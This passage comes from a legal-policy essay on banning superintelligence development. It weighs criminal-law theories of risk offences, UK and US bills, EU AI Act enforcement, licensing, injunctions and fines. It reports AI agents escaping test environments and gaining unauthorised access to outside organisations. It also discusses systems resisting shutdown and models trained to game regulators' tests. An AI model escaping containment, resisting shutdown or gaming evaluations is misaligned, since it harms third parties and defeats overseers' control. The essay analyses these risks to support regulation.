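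Ferzan is not persuaded that practical necessity justifies punishing a driver everyone knows is safe. The state could also convict more guilty people by lowering the standard of proof, she says, but the extra convictions would not make the lower standard fair to innocent people. She asks why a court could not recognise an exception for such a driver at trial.

Her objection is weaker against a licence for the largest training runs than against a speed limit. A racing driver can know that he is safe at 80 miles an hour because he has driven at that speed many times, but no developer can know that a run larger than any before it is safe. The objection is stronger for runs of 10^25 operations, since companies have been training models of that size for years and can say a good deal about the results. A licence is therefore easiest to justify for runs that match or exceed the largest so far, and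 the regulator should raise the threshold as developers gain experience with larger runs.

### Husak's tests for a new crime

In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), Husak complained that philosophers had worked out the limits of the criminal law almost entirely for conduct that causes harm every time, and had made much less progress with offences that punish a risk. His later book *Overcriminalization* (2008) set four tests for those offences. The risk must be substantial, and the law must actually reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish someone who causes the harm being risked directly and on purpose. The accused must be at fault in some way for that harm, not just for the early conduct.

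A ban on superintelligence easily meets the third of these requirements if the final harm is mass death. The requirement that it reduce the risk is harder to meet. If the founders respond to a British ban by moving to a Gulf state and continuing their work there, the ban has punished some people without making anyone safer. The requirement of fault is a serious problem for clause 14 of ControlAI's draft, because a researcher who automates experiments to make small models less deceptive can be guilty under it without any fault concerning superintelligence.

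### Stages 1, 3 and 6 under each test

The table assumes that prosecutors can prove the founders' intent and that the danger is real. None of these authors wrote about training runs, so the entries are estimates of what their theories imply.

| Test | Stage 1: agreement and money | Stage 3: scaling experiments | Stage 6: main run under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg: size and probability of harm against the value of the conduct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
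| Simester and von Hirsch: fair imputation | Doubtful, because so much still has to happen | Arguable | Pass |
| Ashworth and Zedner: intention and remoteness | Doubtful | Arguable | Pass |
| Duff: room to desist | Fail | Probably fail | Pass |
| Husak: four tests for risk offences | Pass only if the ban reduces a substantial risk | The same | The same |
| Alexander and Ferzan: a risk beyond the person's control | Fail | Fail | Pass once the founders cannot be sure of stopping the system |

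A ban is hardest to justify under Alexander and Ferzan's test, because the founders can switch off the main run on any of its 120 days and so may not have released any risk for much of that time. But a system that can resist being switched off might appear before anyone notices. On a generous reading of the test, the founders release the risk when they start a run that could produce such a system, because they cannot know on which day they will lose control.

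*Pre-crime and pre-punishment* sets a stricter standard than any in the table, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, even for an attempt, that the person "will in fact go on to commit the substantive offence". No stage would meet it, because nobody can prove in advance that a method will produce a superintelligence. Shivpuri would also have been acquitted under this standard, because his package of supposed drugs was harmless. The standard would remove so much of the existing law of attempt that it is hard to use as an objection to one new ban.

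Stage 1 is the main point of dispute. Anyone who objects to punishing the founders at that stage should also doubt conspiracy law in general, since English law already punishes two friends who agree in a pub to commit a burglary. The founders have done much more than talk. It seems fair to punish them once they have agreed on the aim and committed serious money to it, provided they can still escape liability by abandoning the project. At stage 3, punishing the engineer who runs the experiments without knowing their purpose fails every test in the table except Feinberg's.

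### When people disagree about the danger

These conclusions assume the danger is real, which people still disputed in late 2026. Miotti wanted governments to ban superintelligence immediately. Tadepalli doubted it would arrive in 2027, and METR judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low.

Some of these people are answering different questions, since a person can believe both that today's models are fairly safe and that a superintelligence would be deadly. METR's judgment about the July models is therefore good evidence against treating their owners as criminals, but weak evidence about the main run.

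Experts' disagreement about the chance of extinction matters little if the test is expected harm. A 10 per cent chance means 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000. Both figures are enormous, although an expert who holds the lower estimate may think the risk well worth taking. The disagreement matters much more if the test is whether the risk was substantial, or whether a reasonable person would have taken it.

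That is another reason for a legislature to set the limit in advance. If it leaves the question to jurors, one developer could receive a life sentence and another could be acquitted for doing the same thing. Legislators who are unsure about the danger could also make the ban expire after, say, five years unless they vote to renew it. ControlAI's draft has no such provision.

### Offences that are too vague

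The legal counterpart to the philosophers' concern with fairness is the rule that people must be able to find out what is forbidden before they act. The House of Lords applied this rule in *R v Rimmington* (2005), when it refused to extend the old offence of public nuisance to cover a series of abusive letters to individuals.

American courts can go further and strike down a vague statute. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. But the court added that jurors can usually apply words like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

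By that standard, the word "substantial" in clause 8 of the British draft is acceptable, but the words after it are worse. Prosecutors must show a substantial risk that the person's activities "could" develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. Much of computer science could do so, and requiring only a risk of that possibility weakens the test further. Jurors would also have to imagine a system that nobody has seen and decide whether it could overcome the army, which is uncomfortably like the exercise that failed in *Johnson*. Deleting "could" and publishing a list of test results that count as evidence of such a system would both help.

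*Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* also objects on political grounds that citizens can govern themselves only if they are politically independent of their government, and that offences designed to pre-empt harm undermine this independence. The draft lets the home secretary add new research aims to the list of crimes if Parliament approves. An AI developer might hesitate to criticise a minister who could propose criminalising its research.

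### Sentences out of proportion

Ordinary endangerment offences usually carry modest penalties. Duff and Marshall cite Germany's maximum of one year in prison for driving while unfit through drink, which rises to five years if the driver actually endangers someone. ControlAI's draft, by contrast, sets the same maximum, life imprisonment, for a researcher who automates experiments and a person who deliberately deploys a finished superintelligence.

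In the interview with Tzannetaki and Billis, Zedner describes a theory in which the gravity of the offence sets the maximum sentence, and aims such as deterrence can affect the sentence only below that ceiling. Under that theory, the size of the possible catastrophe does not by itself justify life imprisonment for a small and distant contribution to it. American courts would be unlikely to enforce such a ceiling. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine.

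Under clause 13 of the draft, the home secretary must give Parliament her evidence that precautions do not restrict activities more than the identified threats require before she can prescribe them. This is close to another of Husak's requirements, that a criminal law should be no more extensive than necessary. It would be sensible to demand the same kind of evidence before any new research aim is added to the list under clause 6, because the offence there carries a far heavier penalty.

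### The presumption of risk in the UK bill

Under clause 8(2), a court presumes a substantial risk if the chief executive's model becomes materially better at a listed skill. That risk is the main difference between a dangerous project and a harmless one.

Duff and Marshall discuss a similar device for drunk driving. A statute could make it a crime to drive while unfit, and presume that anyone over the alcohol limit is unfit. If the state is punishing the driver for being unfit, she must be allowed to show that she was fit. By the same reasoning, if the state condemns the executive for running a risk, she must be allowed to show that there was no risk.

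In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords heard two cases together and compared a drink-driving rule with a terrorism rule. Sheldrake was drunk in his parked car. The court held that it was fair to make him prove he was unlikely to drive, since he knew his own plans and the offence was minor. In the terrorism case, a man accused of belonging to a banned organisation faced up to ten years in prison. A majority ruled that he only had to produce some evidence for his defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove that defence.

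The executive's position is closer to the terrorism case. She faces a life sentence, and she cannot settle whether the risk was substantial by describing her own plans, because experts disagree about it. A court would probably read clause 8(2) as requiring her only to produce some evidence that the risk was not substantial, unless it found the wording too clear to allow that reading.

Under the American rule, the proved fact must make the presumed fact more likely than not. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Leary v. United States* (1969) when it rejected a presumption that anyone who had marijuana knew it was illegally imported. The connection with superintelligence is at least plausible for a model that learns to break into networks without help. It is much weaker for a model that gets better at running an online shop, yet clause 8(2) treats the two skills alike.

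Parliament could limit the presumption to the more dangerous skills and add the words "unless there is evidence to the contrary". But Husak warns that even proof beyond reasonable doubt protects people very little if the state can define crimes however it likes. Prosecutors would not need a presumption about risk under clause 14, because they would not have to prove any risk. If Parliament corrected only clause 8, prosecutors could charge the same automated research under clause 14 and seek the same life sentence.

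## Stopping precursor work with licences, orders and civil penalties

Suppose officials learn on day 10 of the main run that the founders are training a model 100 times larger than the US bill's pause would allow. A prosecution could take years, but the run has only 110 days left. An order to switch off the machines could take effect that afternoon without punishing anyone.

### Why an order is easier to obtain than a conviction

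A regulator enforcing a licence has to show only that a company carried out a training run above a certain size without permission. It doesn't have to prove what the company meant to build, whereas a prosecutor charging the founders with attempt must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they intended to develop superintelligence.

The evidence can also be weaker, because the usual civil standard is that a claim is more likely than not to be true. If electricity bills and chip deliveries make it 70 per cent likely that the company is carrying out an unlicensed run, a jury should acquit, but a civil court could impose a penalty. A minister who needs only a reasonable belief could probably have stopped the run even earlier.

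S. 321, the bill on AI trade with China in the U.S. Congress, makes the same distinction. Only willful violations are crimes, but anyone who violates a prohibition, or the terms of a licence issued under it, faces a civil penalty.

Legislators cannot avoid the protections of a criminal trial by calling a punishment civil. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that a €6 million fine for price-fixing was criminal in substance, although an Italian regulator had imposed it. The fine stood because the company could challenge every part of it in court. If a British regulator had the power to fine a developer 10 per cent of its turnover, the developer would need a similarly full right of appeal.

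### Inspections, notices and directions in the UK bill

Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft lets the home secretary send an inspector to a business that has duties under the Act, or to anyone she reasonably suspects of the main offence or the accelerant offence. The inspector can enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records and demand explanations, and the clause does not require a warrant.

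The inspector can also test the company's models and forbid the company to watch or record the tests. This is sensible because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass.

The power to demand explanations could make a later trial unfair. Refusing to give one without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and clause 37 lets prosecutors use what the inspector learns. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a former chief executive of Guinness had not had a fair trial, because prosecutors used answers that inspectors had forced him to give. The draft should stop prosecutors from using forced answers against the person who gave them.

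If the inspector finds the main run, the home secretary can give the company a suspension notice under clause 26. She must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The notice can order the company to stop the run or stop using its chips.

Clause 29 allows an emergency direction even if nobody has broken the Act or is likely to. The home secretary must reasonably believe that a precursor skill in the company's system has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security. This would cover the chief executive whose company's AI office assistant unexpectedly becomes very good at breaking into networks.

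An emergency direction has better safeguards than a suspension notice. The home secretary must set out her evidence and consider whether a milder measure would work. The direction lasts at most six months, and she can renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament her reasons. A suspension notice must state its grounds and length, but the draft sets no maximum length. A minister who wanted to avoid Parliament could therefore claim that a breach was likely and suspend the work for ten years. The limits in clause 29 should apply to both powers.

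The draft provides no appeal against either order. A company could ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully, but the court would not normally make the decision again itself.

The Act also leaves a gap in who can receive an order. A suspension notice must go to a person who has broken the Act or is likely to, and an emergency direction must go to a person who developed or operates the system. An innocent cloud provider may fit neither description, even though it can turn the machines off. The inspector has no power to turn them off herself. If the founders ignored the order, the police could arrest them, but it would be quicker to let the home secretary direct whoever controls the machines or their electricity to shut them down.

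Anyone who disobeys the civil order without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. The criminal trial is much simpler because prosecutors have to prove that the company received the order and kept training, but not what it was trying to build.

### The American pause and the charters that follow

The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill is more like a moratorium on a whole class of work than an order to one company. Stan reports that it would start immediately. It would block the main run but not the pilot.

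The company could apply for a charter once the new department had staff and rules in place. It would need final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. The department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as bypassing a shutdown command. The chief executive might get permission for her office assistant, but the founders could not get it for a superintelligence because the permanent ban would still apply.

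The condition for ending the pause is a weak point because it depends on politicians who may disagree with the law. A Congress that refused to fund the department could make the pause permanent. A president who opposed the pause could fill the posts quickly, publish minimal rules and declare the department ready. A better condition would list the rules and tests the department must have in place, and require Congress to vote if they are not ready within, say, two years.

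Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Stopping the buildings

The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre. The definition covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks, whatever their purpose.

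This rule is easy to check because officials can see a building site. They do not need to know what a company intends or what its models can do. The example company's 100,000 chips need well over 100 megawatts, so at stage 2 it would have to find space that was already equipped. But the bill does not restrict training in existing data centres, so the main run would be legal if the chips were already running when the bill became law.

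The moratorium would be hard to end. Congress would have to pass laws on the approval of AI products, job losses, electricity bills, the climate, local consent and union jobs, and state expressly that the moratorium was over. Most of these subjects have little to do with superintelligence. A legislator concerned only with superintelligence might still find the export rule useful, because it would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would obstruct founders who planned to move to the Gulf.

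S. 4214 sets no fine or prison term. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. A builder who needed no further permits could ignore these measures until the government persuaded a court to intervene.

### Compulsory testing and a daily fine

Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers of advanced AI systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. This would include developers that had only taken steps to start a training run. The bill would not stop any training, but it would bar developers from releasing a system unless they had complied. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

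The developer has to take part in the tests and answer every request, but it could still release its model if it did badly on every test. The programme would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. It would also draw up options for Congress, which could include nationalisation.

The example company could therefore join, send in its weights and finish the main run legally while officials watched. Stage 7 would not count as deployment, because the bill defines that as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. The information would still help officials decide when to use a stronger power, if another law gave them one.

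It is unclear whether the daily fine is a civil penalty. The bill never calls it one, and it says that a violator "shall be fined", the usual wording in American criminal statutes. If Congress wants regulators to impose the fine without a criminal trial, the bill should say so.

### European powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

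The first test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

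Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case rely on that exemption, since both incidents happened in tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that may come from "development" as well as from sale and use. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

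The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, because a duty to reduce the risks of development would achieve little if it began only after development ended. But the exemption is worded broadly, and a court may be reluctant to fine a company under an unclear rule. The Commission's position is strongest for a model that a developer has already released and is still testing.

The example company would be a harder case. It could train in secret, release nothing and use its agents only to design their successor. If the exemption covers all of that, European officials could not intervene until the work was finished. A ban on superintelligence should require a licence before training starts, and limit any research exemption to training runs below a fixed size.

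### Injunctions and contempt of court

Officials who can't issue orders themselves can ask a judge for an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period.

A longer injunction before trial is harder to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), where environmental groups sought to restrict navy sonar that can injure whales, the Supreme Court held that people seeking an injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Government lawyers could hardly prove that the main run was likely to cause a catastrophe. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the court applied the same test to a federal labour regulator because Congress had not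 clearly told judges to use another one. Congress should therefore state in the ban that a judge must halt an unlicensed run even without proof of harm.

A person who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. In England, the maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the breach must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. American judges can also impose fines that grow until the person obeys. When Yonkers, New York, refused in 1988 to carry out a court-approved public housing plan, a federal judge fined the city $100 for the first day and doubled the fine daily. An appeals court capped the fine at $1 million a day, and the council gave in when the fine was close to the cap.

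Without a cap, a fine that started at $100 and doubled daily would add up to about $1.7 billion by day 24. But an American court can impose such fines without a jury only to make somebody obey. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out $52 million of contempt fines because they punished a union for past disobedience without a criminal trial.

### What the penalties would cost

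At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the company's 100,000 chips cost $7.2 million a day, or $864 million for the 120-day run. The example company has no sales, so the table uses an established company with a turnover of $40 billion doing the same run.

| Measure | Cost to the company | Compared with the $864 million run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 120 days | $120 million | 14% |
| European maximum of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 139% |
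| 10% of turnover, the UK bill's maximum after a conviction | $4 billion | 463% |
| Six-month order that leaves the chips idle | About $1.3 billion | About 150% |

The daily fine would add little to the cost of the run. The percentage fines are larger, but the company will weigh them against the profit it expects. Suppose it expects $3 billion in profit from the model and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a fine. On average, the European fine would then cost it $600 million and the British one $2 billion, so the run would still be profitable. If inspections raised the chance to 90 per cent, the British fine would cost $3.6 billion on average and make the run unprofitable, but the European fine would still be too small to do so.

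An order on day 30, by contrast, takes away the profit, because the company would have spent $216 million on a model it could not finish. But a six-month direction mistakenly issued against a harmless project could cost more than the largest European fine, and ControlAI's draft offers no compensation.

That draft also has no large civil fine. Its only civil penalty applies to suppliers that break the monitoring rules, and clause 21 does not set an amount or a procedure for it.

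### How regulation fails

A regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on the industry's own employees, because few people outside the leading companies understand the largest models and those companies pay far more than governments do. Clause 31 of the British draft lets the home secretary delegate her powers only to a public authority, but clause 25 lets her engage anyone to test a model. The draft should therefore bar people with a financial interest in the developer or its rivals from doing this testing.

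Appeals can also take longer than the work an order is meant to stop. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and Intel finally won the litigation over that fine in 2024. Such a delay over a fine is only unfair or expensive, but if a court suspended a stop order during an appeal, the company could finish its training run in four months. The order should therefore stay in force during the appeal, but a judge should review it within about a week, and the government should compensate the developer if the order was unreasonable.

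Large companies may treat even record fines as a business expense. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, and its share price rose on the day newspapers reported the figure because investors had expected something worse.

None of these tools works against a training run that officials do not know about. The founders would not apply for a licence, since a truthful application would amount to a confession. The most likely applicants are developers of products such as office assistants. A licensing requirement still makes the founders' secrecy useful evidence, because once inspectors find an unlicensed run, the founders cannot claim they were simply making a lawful product.

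### Whether crime should be only a backstop

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move up through warnings and civil penalties to prosecution and loss of the licence. Under this approach, a ban on developing superintelligence should use criminal law mainly against people who train without a licence, lie to get one or defy an order. Developers would know in advance which acts were crimes, and jurors would not have to imagine a superintelligence. An engineer who ran scaling experiments but did none of these things would be unlikely to face prosecution.

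Supporters of tougher laws reply that only prison deters, because shareholders pay a company's fines but an executive has to serve her own sentence.

That is a good argument for making prison available, but a weaker one for very long sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A two-year sentence for defying an order, with inspectors who can find the training run, may therefore deter more than a life sentence that requires proving intent afterwards.

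However, the backstop does not cover the start of the project. If a licence is required only from 10^25 operations, the founders can sign their paper, raise $5 billion, run their experiments and finish the pilot without one. They might also obtain a charter by describing the main run as work on an office assistant. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, normally punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutors would have to prove the lie, and so would again have to establish what the founders intended. An offence of deliberately working towards a superintelligence is still needed for the founders. For everyone else, it would be fairer to reserve prison for people who knowingly train without a licence or keep training after an order to stop.
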